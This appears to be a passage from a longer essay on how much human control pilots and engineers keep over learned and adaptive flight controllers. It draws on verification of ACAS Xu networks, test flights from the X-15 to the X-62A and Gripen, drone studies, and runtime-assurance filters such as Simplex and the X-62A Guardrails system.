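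The safety proof succeeded under narrower conditions. If the aircraft carrying the system flew at about 590 to 710 knots, the rounded version never let the two aircraft collide. Checking the 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, but an engineer could use the rounded version in flight instead.

Bak and Tran showed that the networks could cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, without any fault in the sensors or the aircraft. The word "unsafe" in their title should be read with care, because they tested an early prototype and a system that causes a few collisions may still prevent many more.

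### How large a network can anyone verify?

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex, but ACAS Xu was still one of the test problems in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which seven tools tried to prove or refute statements about networks in 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which reflects how little use an untrustworthy verifier is. The researchers still call neural network verification an open problem.

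There is no single record for the largest verified network, because the difficulty depends on what has to be proved. Several tools attempted problems based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But verifying an image classifier usually means proving that tiny changes to one particular picture can't change its label. That may be easier, even for a huge network, than proving something about a small network in every situation an aircraft could meet.

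A method like Bak and Tran's only has to run the network on each case, so the number of measurements matters more than the number of weights. Five measurements with ten possible values each make 100,000 cases, while 1,000 pixels with ten possible values each make 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A small network that flies an aircraft from a few instrument readings is therefore a realistic candidate for proof, but proof is much harder for one that flies from a camera image.

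Engineers who can't prove that a learned controller is safe may settle for a statistical guarantee that it is likely to be safe. *Science of Safe AI* warns that such guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in use. They are weakest in unusual conditions, when a pilot is most likely to need to take over.

### Is ordinary flight software any clearer?

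Defenders of learned controllers can reply that pilots don't understand conventional flight software either. Nothing in the Lion Air cockpit identified MCAS, although engineers had written every line of its code. The A330's crew would have had to know the rule that silenced the stall warning at very low airspeeds to make sense of it. A learned controller that clearly displayed its goal and limits could easily give a pilot more information than either of these systems did.

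That reply is right about the cockpit, but the difference affects engineers, who can read a programmed rule, find the fault and change only that rule. Investigators could explain exactly why MCAS kept acting, for example. Engineers usually repair a network by retraining it, as the ACAS Xu researchers planned to do to fix the inconsistent advice, but retraining can change the network's behaviour elsewhere. They then have to repeat any proofs, because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to another. Kaulen and colleagues add that verification has a long record of success with traditionally designed systems, but not yet with networks.

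The 2-gigabyte table in ACAS Xu was the output of a calculation, as the network is, and nobody could learn how it behaves by reading through it. An engineer could look up an entry and compare it with its neighbours, but can do much the same by running the network on nearby inputs. In both cases, the part that people wrote and can explain is the goal given to the calculation, which was to balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert. The people who set that balance can answer for it. Whether they understand the resulting controller well enough to satisfy the tracing condition depends on how thoroughly they have tested it. They can know much more about a small network with a handful of inputs than most pilots know about their autopilot.

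## How much control have people kept over learned controllers in flight?

Engineers were already flying aircraft with self-adjusting controllers in the 1960s. In almost every trial since then, a person has been able to switch the controller off, but few reports record how often anyone did.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that dropped from a B-52 bomber and climbed to the edge of space. A controller with fixed gains suited it badly, because a tail movement that turns the aircraft sharply in thick air does almost nothing in thin air. The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, a controller that changed its own gains in flight and automatically started using small thrusters when the control surfaces lost their effect. Engineers had written the rule for these adjustments, so the MH-96 adapted but did not learn in the modern sense.

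NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reported high reliability over 65 flights. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the 65th, on 15 November 1967. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc a minute after launch, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. Ground controllers acknowledged them and kept telling him he was in good shape.

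The nose had drifted to the right during an earlier manoeuvre. Adams switched to a second stick that fired the thrusters directly, but he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. He also seems to have misread his main attitude display, which he had set to a rarely used mode. The aircraft spun three times and came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96, which had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

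Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the system. He had the authority to do so, but his information was poor and his workload extremely high. Ground control had more time to think, and Barshi and colleagues believe it could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission when the first faults appeared.

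Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because very few crewed aircraft had flown with such systems.

### A neural network and two pilots on an F-15

NASA went further with a modified F-15 between 1999 and 2009. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. In the first, neural networks estimated how the aircraft was behaving, but the flight controls never made full use of the estimates. In the second, which began flying in 2006, networks changed the commands themselves.

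The networks were meant to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, tested this by freezing the left half of the horizontal tail. Pulling the stick back then rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the ordinary controller's commands. Leaving out a damping term, each weight changed 80 times a second by

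ΔW = −G × error × input × Δt

where the error measures how far the aircraft's response differs from the intended one, the input is the signal that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. Small errors changed nothing, because the engineers had added a dead zone to stop the networks from chasing every wobble. They also capped the weights and put safety monitors in a separate processor.

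Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the networks, Pilot A at first gave the damaged aircraft a 6 for closing in and a 5 for holding position. On a later day, he rated the aircraft 3 for both tasks with the same failure because he had learned to fly it, which left little for the networks to improve.

With the networks on, pitch control generally improved, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent. But Pilot B rated the sideways handling 7 in two of his three tests. He had run into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, so the networks did not respond to the oscillation.

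Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of the odd roll response to a single weight and calculated that increasing another weight would have corrected it. They could do this because each network was a short sum of inputs, each multiplied by a weight.

Pilot A flew with the same three failures and encountered no oscillation. The researchers note that pilots had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally, which could affect how the network's weights adjusted. The pilot and the network were therefore adapting to each other, and the controller depended partly on who was flying. If Pilot B had taken over from Pilot A halfway through, he would have been flying a controller that Pilot A had helped to shape.

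The paper reports ratings but not the number of disengagements. Emami and colleagues say that later changes to the networks brought significant improvements, but the programme raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour during unexpected faults. NASA's next project, which began in 2009, aimed to develop adaptive controllers that engineers could check more thoroughly.

### Learning to fly a passenger jet in twenty seconds

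NASA later used a small uncrewed aircraft to test controllers that work out how an aircraft behaves while flying it. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes three modes for these tests. In full autonomy, the remote pilot's only control was the option to take over completely, which he could do at any time by switching to a safety mode and steering the aircraft directly.

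Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology then tried reinforcement learning on a crewed Cessna Citation, a business jet. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe a controller that started with no model of the aircraft and no training. In each trial, it spent the first 20 to 25 seconds moving the controls and observing the response, then tried to follow a commanded rate of pitch or roll. The team erased everything the controller had learned before the next trial.

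Five of the first ten trials failed. In two of these failures, the controller had the wrong sign for the aircraft's response, and in one of the two it issued inverted commands. The remaining eleven trials all succeeded, including some with the landing gear or flaps extended. By then the controller was updating itself continuously instead of learning first and flying afterwards.

Konatala and colleagues list every trial, including the bad ones, which makes their results unusually informative. But a computer generated the pitch and roll commands, the controller handled one axis at a time, and the study deliberately left out how a pilot would interact with the controller. A controller that learns the wrong sign pushes the nose down when it should pull up, and the study didn't measure how quickly a crew who weren't expecting this would understand what was happening.

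### Fighter jets with a safety pilot aboard

The best-known flights took place on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. In a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA, software agents trained by machine learning flew it in practice dogfights. Earlier agents had won all five contests against human pilots in simulators, but according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), they had not yet been trained to follow safety guidelines.

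DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in the first real flights, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in the simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the deputy commandant of the test pilot school as saying that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed the aircraft cover 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot had to judge the pass before it happened.

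The safety pilots could disengage the agent with a switch that worked independently of its software. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to use it during the dogfights. Kohler works for the Air Force wing that ran the tests. The Pentagon did not publish who won the dogfights.

The unused switch is good evidence that the agents kept to the rules of these contests. Whether it shows more than that depends on how the tests were arranged. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), an earlier hazard analysis for a controller intended for the X-62A or a Learjet, describes the method. Engineers confine the experiment to part of the flight envelope, so that a safety pilot has room to recover if the aircraft crosses the boundary. They plan every scenario in advance and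 try it in simulation first. These preparations give the safety pilot more time, which is one of the four means of intervention.

The opponents were also easier to observe than real ones would be. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, says that the X-62A's work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. These are planned for later programmes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes separate flights on the same aircraft that tested a safety filter, but the filter was supervising a human pilot.

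The ease of changing controllers on the X-62A could become a problem elsewhere. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another within minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for two programmes within hours of each other. A test pilot gets a briefing on each agent. But if an ordinary pilot's controller were changed between a morning and an afternoon flight, some of what he had learned about its behaviour would no longer apply, even though the cockpit looked the same.

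Swedish trials tested a learned agent on a fighter already in production. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E during three flights in May and June. Centaur manoeuvred against opponents beyond visual range, and Breaking Defense reports that the third flight was against a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board to take over if needed.

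Accounts differ on Centaur's role in firing. Saab says that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that it issued fire commands. If Saab is right, a person still had to act before a missile could leave the aircraft. But Centaur had chosen the position and the moment, and a pilot who hadn't flown the approach might have little basis for refusing, so the pilot's consent could become the mere button-pressing that Article 36 warned about.

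### Drones that fly faster than people can correct

The US Air Force's two prototype "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. They are relevant here mainly because one person is expected to direct several aircraft. The Air Force has said little publicly about how much of their flying is learned, so they can't yet serve as evidence about learned controllers.

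The evidence from a much smaller aircraft is clearer. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network to chase other drones using one camera. The network sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder fifty times a second, bypassing the conventional autopilot completely. The researchers wrote a reward that favours closing in on the target and penalises abrupt commands or flying close to a stall.

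The network intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing drones in real flight, but van Hamersveld and colleagues report that the remote pilot interrupted two of six runs at a stationary virtual target. This is one of the few published figures for how often a person stepped in. Six runs are too few to estimate a rate, but a third is well above the X-62A's zero.

The loss of time is more serious because the drone is intended as an interceptor, and an operational version would carry explosives. People currently steer most interceptors by hand during the final approach. If the network takes over that phase, the person's decision moves back to the launch, or to the last moment when an operator watching a video link could call off the attack. The operator then controls an individual attack only if they know which target the network is steering toward.

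Racing drones leave even less time. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a quadcopter flown by a learned policy, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots take about 220. At 90 km/h, a drone travels 5.5 metres in 220 milliseconds, which can be enough to miss a gate and hit a wall on a tight course. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, whose network commanded the motors directly, beat human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

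Someone beside the course can cut the quadcopter's motors, but it then falls, so the operator can end the flight without being able to correct it. This is acceptable over an empty course surrounded by nets, and the people who put up the nets exercised most of the human control. By contrast, a pilot who disconnects an airliner's autopilot still has an aircraft that glides and responds to the controls.

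| Trial | What the controller commanded | Who could override it | Overrides | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15, 1967 | Control surfaces and thrusters | The pilot | Pilot apparently forgot to disengage | NASA |
| F-15, from 2006 | Corrections to pitch, roll and yaw | The pilot, with automatic monitors | No count given | NASA |
| Citation, 2022–23 | Pitch or roll rate, one axis at a time | The crew | Outside the study; 5 of 21 trials failed | The developers, peer-reviewed |
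| X-62A, 2023 | Dogfighting manoeuvres | Safety pilots | None in the dogfights | US Air Force |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Combat manoeuvres and cues to fire | Safety pilot | None announced | Saab and Helsing |
| Interceptor drone, 2026 | Throttle and all control surfaces | Remote pilot | 2 of 6 runs at a virtual target | The developers |
| Racing drones, 2023 and 2025 | Thrust and rotation, or the motors directly | An operator who could cut the power | Correction in flight impractical | The developers |

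### Flying a controller and certifying one

No civil aviation authority is known to have certified a learned controller for an airliner's primary flight controls, which govern pitch, roll and yaw. Certification allows any qualified crew to fly a type of aircraft with passengers, in any conditions its manual permits, whereas permission for a test flight covers a particular aircraft, crew and plan.

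Researchers and regulators seem to regard civil certification of learned flight controllers as still some way off. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the Citation flights as a world first for that category of aircraft in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, and treat the difficulty of checking such controllers as a main obstacle to their use. In 2026 the European regulator was still proposing how its guidance might cover reinforcement learning. Armed forces approve their own aircraft, so the X-62A and the Gripen needed no civil certificate, and small drones can often fly without one.

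Regulators have approved ACAS Xa and Garmin's Autoland, which are similar in some ways to a learned controller with authority over the control surfaces, but neither is one. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, takes its advice from a calculated table like the one behind ACAS Xu, but the table is fixed, engineers can test it exhaustively in simulation, and the crew flies the aircraft. Autoland flies the aircraft all the way to the runway, but it uses conventionally programmed rules.

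Kohler says machine learning has historically been kept out of flight-critical systems because of high risk and a lack of independent control. On the X-62A, the safety pilot provided that control. An airline using a similar agent would have to find another source of independent control or show that its ordinary pilots could provide it.

### How far do a few clean flights reach?

Even if all 21 of the X-62A's test flights had been dogfights and nobody had touched the switch in any of them, the record couldn't rule out that a safety pilot would need it once in every eight flights. If the chance of needing the switch were p per flight, the chance of 21 flights in a row without needing it would be (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 13 per cent.

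Rules for large airliners require that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. That limit is not directly comparable to a disengagement rate, because a disengagement is far less serious than a crash, but a programme of a few dozen flights could not come close to demonstrating a failure rate that low.

The calculation also assumes that every flight tested the same controller, but the X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those 21 flights. Rapid correction is the purpose of a test programme and probably made the agents safer, but it makes the early flights weaker evidence about the final version.

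Nearly all the results come from the people who built or flew the controllers, though that doesn't make them false. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes published a finding that must have been unwelcome to the programme, and the Citation team published its failures. Announcements by manufacturers and air forces deserve more caution, because a company selling a product has little reason to mention flights on which the pilot took over. As with ordinary autopilots, a full record of disengagements would be more useful than several more demonstrations.

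### The ordinary crew and the remote supervisor

A safety pilot on the X-62A knew that the agent might misbehave, had studied the manoeuvre beforehand and had little else to do. The simulator experiments in which pilots expected an emergency suggest that such a pilot will respond far better than an airline crew in the sixth hour of a quiet flight. Short, exciting test flights also don't reproduce the boredom of the Uber safety driver's job.

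The trials support the claim that an expert can briefly supervise a learned controller within a restricted flight envelope, but they give almost no evidence on whether an ordinary crew can do so for years. DARPA's programme set out to measure how much pilots trust an agent to fly, which is closer to what an airline would need to know. Too little or too much trust leads a pilot to interrupt a good manoeuvre or fail to stop a bad one.

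Someone who supervises several aircraft from the ground faces an additional problem with time. Suppose that each of five aircraft needs help about once an hour, at random, and that each problem takes three minutes to resolve. While the supervisor deals with one aircraft, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs help is

1 − e^(−4 × 3/60) ≈ 18 per cent

With 20 aircraft it rises to about 61 per cent. The second aircraft has to wait, and whether it can do so safely depends on how much height and clear air it has.

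This version is optimistic because it assumes the problems are independent. Aircraft in the same area meet the same storm, and if they all carry the same frozen policy, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose all five then have a minute before recovery becomes impossible. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds for each can save two of them, and the other three will have to recover without the supervisor's help.

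## Can a loop be built so that people can still steer it?

When several aircraft need help at once, some can rely only on protections engineers built in before the flight. The same protections can stop a pilot from doing something he has good reason to do. Every design must therefore specify whether the pilot or the protection has final authority when they conflict.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

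On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This lets engineers add flight-envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within the speeds, loads and attitudes at which it can safely fly. Airbus (2023) traces its version largely to the A320 of 1988. In ordinary operation, the software prevents stalls, excessive speed, steep banks, extreme pitch angles and loads that could damage the structure. These are hard limits, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the strongest pull-up the software permits. The protections survive any single system failure, but some or all of them can be lost after several failures, as the stall protection was on Air France 447.

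Boeing gave its 777 soft limits. As the aircraft approaches one, the control column becomes heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it. The pilot can also turn off the main flight computers with a guarded overhead switch, so that the pilot's controls command the surfaces directly.

Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, compared the two designs for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. His team flew an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through the escape manoeuvre for terrain ahead, which combines full thrust with a hard pull-up. The 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage. Pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330, because they could pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing was to a stall. Yet none of the US airlines that flew these Airbus models had been following that procedure,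 because they didn't think it prudent.

In this manoeuvre, the hard limit slightly reduces the pilot's authority and greatly reduces the skill and time the pilot needs. That seems a good trade if the designers have set the limit in the right place.

Rogers's team still preferred soft limits because they thought designers could not foresee every situation. Rogers admits this was a subjective judgement. In Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. The software blocked reverse thrust until there was weight on both main wheels, so the pilots could not use it at first, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Early F-16s also had hard limits. Their designers had not predicted a kind of deep stall, and the software blocked the control movements a pilot needed to get out of it. Pilots had to eject until engineers added a manual override.

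An airliner's normal load limit is 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), but the rules require a margin of 50 per cent before the structure fails, which takes it to about 3.8 g. For an aircraft in a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the pull-up formula given earlier puts the height lost at about 164 metres at 2.5 g and 88 metres at 3.8 g. If the ground is 120 metres below, a pilot held to 2.5 g by a hard limit hits it, while a pilot with a soft limit may escape with a damaged aircraft. Aviation Today (1999) wrote that a pilot with soft limits could pull 5 g if necessary. Rogers calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, but added that no engineering analysis supported the figure.

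Some limits, such as airlines' caps on engine thrust, exist to save fuel and reduce engine wear rather than for safety. Rogers describes an airline that capped the engines of its A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. In simulated encounters with a sudden change of wind after take-off, an A320 with roughly 10 per cent more thrust lost an average of 395 feet instead of 495. It is hard to see why a decision about maintenance costs should override a pilot who is about to hit the ground. On the MD-90, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, pilots can push the throttles through a stop to get the extra thrust.

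Rogers proposed keeping hard limits but adding a button that removes them. The button would let pilots override a limit that the designer got wrong, but it would also let them make some of the mistakes that the limits prevent. A pilot as confused as the one flying Air France 447 might press it. An override is most useful when the pilot can tell that the limit is wrong, and a false sensor reading can make that difficult.

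The industry has not settled the question. SKYbrary's *SE040* recommends that new designs have protection "using hard or soft limits". Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. As with the earlier comparison of aircraft generations, part of that fall has other causes. Airbus also names Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft that have such protection, so the figure can't show that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

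### A checked system around an unchecked one

Envelope protection was designed for human pilots, but the same approach can contain a learned controller that nobody has been able to verify. In this use, called runtime assurance, a simpler, verified system monitors the controller and overrides it near a safety limit.

The oldest common form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a monitor that checks for danger, a backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch that selects either the backup's command or the main controller's. The main controller can be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot. In automatic ground-collision avoidance, for example, the backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

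*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the switch as a rule. The computer predicts the state that the desired command would put the system in at the next moment. If that state is safe, the computer passes the command through unaltered. Otherwise, it uses the backup's command instead.

"Safe" has to mean more than "not yet crashed". Suppose that a drone is flying towards a fence at 10 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 9 metres from the fence it has hit nothing, but no command can save it. The safe states are therefore those from which the backup can still stop in time, and the useful margin is

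h = distance to the fence − stopping distance

A Simplex switch lets the drone fly on at full speed until h is almost zero and then brakes as hard as it can.

This design suits learned controllers because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup, which can be small, and not the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance either, if the computer checks the backup's safety during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s using neural networks provably avoided collisions with each other, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The computer can, for example, keep the last recovery path that passed the check, so that the aircraft can follow it if the next one fails.

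A control barrier function begins to correct earlier and more gently. Its rule limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

change in h per step ≥ −αh

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the drone may use up a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. At 10 metres per second it covers 1 metre per step, so it can fly freely while h is above 10 metres. If it is still going that fast when h is 5 metres, it may lose only half a metre of margin per step. Braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough, because slowing down also shortens the stopping distance. At h = 0 it has to brake fully.

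A filter of this kind usually selects the permitted command closest to the one the pilot or controller requested. If the pilot is already braking hard enough, the filter passes the command through unchanged.

Both approaches have problems. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for small computers that must respond quickly, and argues that barrier-function filters can chatter (make rapid back-and-forth corrections) and need a lot of computing in flight. Designs that blend two controllers pass control between them continuously, and engineers find the mixture hard to verify.

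### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested a blending design called Guardrails on the X-62A, which also flew the learned dogfighting agents. According to their paper, it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The command that reaches the aircraft is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's input + λ × backup's input

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

Here λ is the backup's share of control, β determines how sharply that share rises near a limit, and h is the safety margin. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. To find h, the computer simulates that turn from the aircraft's current position and takes the smallest clearance along the way. A diving aircraft 900 feet above its altitude floor may therefore have a margin of only 100 feet.

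Suppose β is 0.01 per foot. The pilot is pushing the nose down and commanding 0.2 g, while the backup commands 1.5 g.

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Command to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.007 | 0.21 g |
| 200 feet | 0.14 | 0.38 g |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 0.68 g |
| 50 feet | 0.61 | 0.99 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1.5 g |

Level flight takes 1 g, so in a shallow descent the aircraft stops steepening its path when the margin is about 50 feet, even though the pilot is still pushing. Closer to the limit, it starts to pull up. The pilot's input has less and less effect, but the controls never suddenly stop responding.

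The team flew 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot was told to break the limits. In one test, the altitude floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. He tried to fly through the ceiling and later the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The backup's share of control never reached 1 in that test, so the pilot always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, the backup's share dropped quickly.

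The pilot did feel the blending as a gentle up-and-down bounce while he pushed against the floor. As the aircraft rose, the margin grew and he regained some control under the formula, which he used to push down again. A steeper blending curve would reduce the bouncing but take control from him sooner, and the team decided that his authority near the limit mattered more.

Guardrails limited the load differently, by never commanding less than 0.2 g or more than 4 g, however hard the pilot pulled. The measured load went past these limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft did not respond exactly as the simple model predicted.

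The hardest tests added a geofence, a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross. In one, the pilot flew up to the fence and spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into it. The backup's share stayed close to 1 throughout, so he had almost no control over which way the aircraft banked. In another, he spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the fence, the floor and the load limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft from crossing the fence or the floor, but the load again went slightly over its limits. The pilot could not override the limits while Guardrails was running, but he could take over completely, and one test ended when he did.

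The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point, with no wind and an angle of attack of zero. If an aircraft takes 20 seconds to turn parallel to the fence, a 50-knot wind blowing towards the fence carries it about 500 metres farther than the model predicts. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A slow aircraft may be unable to perform the pull-up that the backup commands, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. They defend the simple model by noting that similar filters have protected drones and walking robots using even cruder models. That is reasonable support, but the floor and fence in the Edwards Air Force Base tests were virtual boundaries in empty airspace, so a small error could not hurt anyone.

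Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology for robots. The paper still reports the overshoots, the bouncing and Guardrails' tendency to step in earlier than necessary.

### What a human test pilot can stand in for

The paper's introduction says that Guardrails also supervises AI-based flight controllers, but these flights did not test that. The formula doesn't depend on where the input comes from, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly severe test. The flights are therefore good evidence that the filter can hold a limit against persistent bad commands.

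A learned policy could still cause trouble that no pilot would, because it may change its command fifty times a second, faster than any hand could. The proof also assumes that the desired command doesn't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. Many networks with smoothly varying outputs meet this condition, but controllers that switch between fixed options do not, such as the collision-avoidance networks that changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Such jumps may do little harm at the limit itself, where the backup has full control, but someone would have to test this in flight.

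A filter that contains a policy's faults can also hide them. If a policy keeps steering towards the fence and Guardrails keeps turning the aircraft away, the flight path looks safe, and the supervising pilot may conclude that the policy is working. An autopilot can similarly hide the fact that one wing is heavy until it has no aileron travel left to correct for it.

The filter also overrides a person who takes over. Suppose a learned controller fails and the pilot takes control, intending to land at the nearest runway, which lies beyond the fence. If the filter stays on, it will turn the aircraft away from the runway. If one switch disconnects both the controller and the filter, he loses the altitude floor before he has had time to get his bearings. Separate switches avoid this dilemma, but the pilot then has to work out which system is moving the aircraft. *Science of Safe AI* calls for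 control systems that use the judgement of operators who may override them in exceptional conditions. For a filter, this means that the people who choose the fence and the value of β decide beforehand which limits a person may cross.

### Feeling in control

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gradual correction feels different from a sudden override. In a car-racing simulator, 83 volunteers drove for five minutes unaided and then for ten minutes with a smooth barrier-function filter, a filter that took over completely at the last possible moment, or no help. Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how close the car was to danger, so the safety system was itself learned and its margin was approximate.

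Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than unaided drivers. The smooth and last-moment filters did not differ significantly in safety. The smooth filter altered drivers' commands for more of the session than the last-moment filter did (30.3 per cent against 19.7 per cent), but its average alteration was much smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers reported feeling more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-moment one, and not significantly less in control than drivers with no filter.

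Oh and colleagues measure human control by how much a filter changes the driver's input, and by that measure the smooth filter did better. But drivers using it had help nearly a third of the time and felt about as much in control as those who had no help. This is pleasant for the driver, but it becomes a problem if he later has to explain a crash and doesn't know how much of the steering was his.

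*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared drivers' sense of control with measured control more directly. The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car automatically held its speed at 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and the drivers had to steer past slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them.

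Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously, and the car followed the combined force. In *traded control*, the automation stopped steering completely as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a light touch, and began to resume after the driver had relaxed for a second. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The drivers knew the system might fail, but not when.

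After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car had understood them, whether they had understood the car and whether they felt responsible. The researchers recorded reaction times, steering forces, how close the car came to a collision and several other measures.

Shared control did better than traded control on four of the eight measures where a difference was predicted. Drivers responded faster to the failure, used less force at the worst moment, stayed further from a collision and intervened more often. The other four measures, including the smoothness of the path, showed no clear difference. Part of the gap in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. They timed responses in shared control from the moment the two forces conflicted, and in traded control from the moment authority passed to the driver. The modes were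 also deliberately basic, and traded control lacked the spoken or other audible takeover requests that a real car might give.

Felt control agreed with these measurements when the two modes were compared as a whole, since drivers also tended to report more control in shared control. Across individual drives it did not. After allowing for the mode, drivers who reacted *more slowly* to the failure felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because it should also have slowed reactions in the mode that felt more controllable, and reactions there were faster. George and colleagues suggest instead that drivers who react early need only a small correction and hardly notice making it, while those who react late make a large one and feel that they have averted the danger.

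Only one of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour held up. The less drivers' steering conflicted with the automation's, the more they felt that the car understood them. The car followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, so a feeling of mutual understanding can come from well-tuned steering forces alone.

With only 24 drivers, the study could easily have missed real links, and George and colleagues present it mainly as a method. Still, the study shows why a questionnaire can't establish that a person has meaningful control. In the earlier experiment with a drone crash, people with no meaningful choice felt that lack, so feelings are some evidence, though they seem better for detecting a complete absence of control than for measuring how much control someone has.

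The designs differ most in what happens when the person and the device disagree.

| Design | Who prevails in a disagreement | The person's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits (Airbus) | The software, at the limit | No simple switch |
| Soft limits (Boeing 777) | The pilot, by pulling harder | A guarded switch overhead |
| Simplex | The backup, once the margin has gone | Depends on the design |
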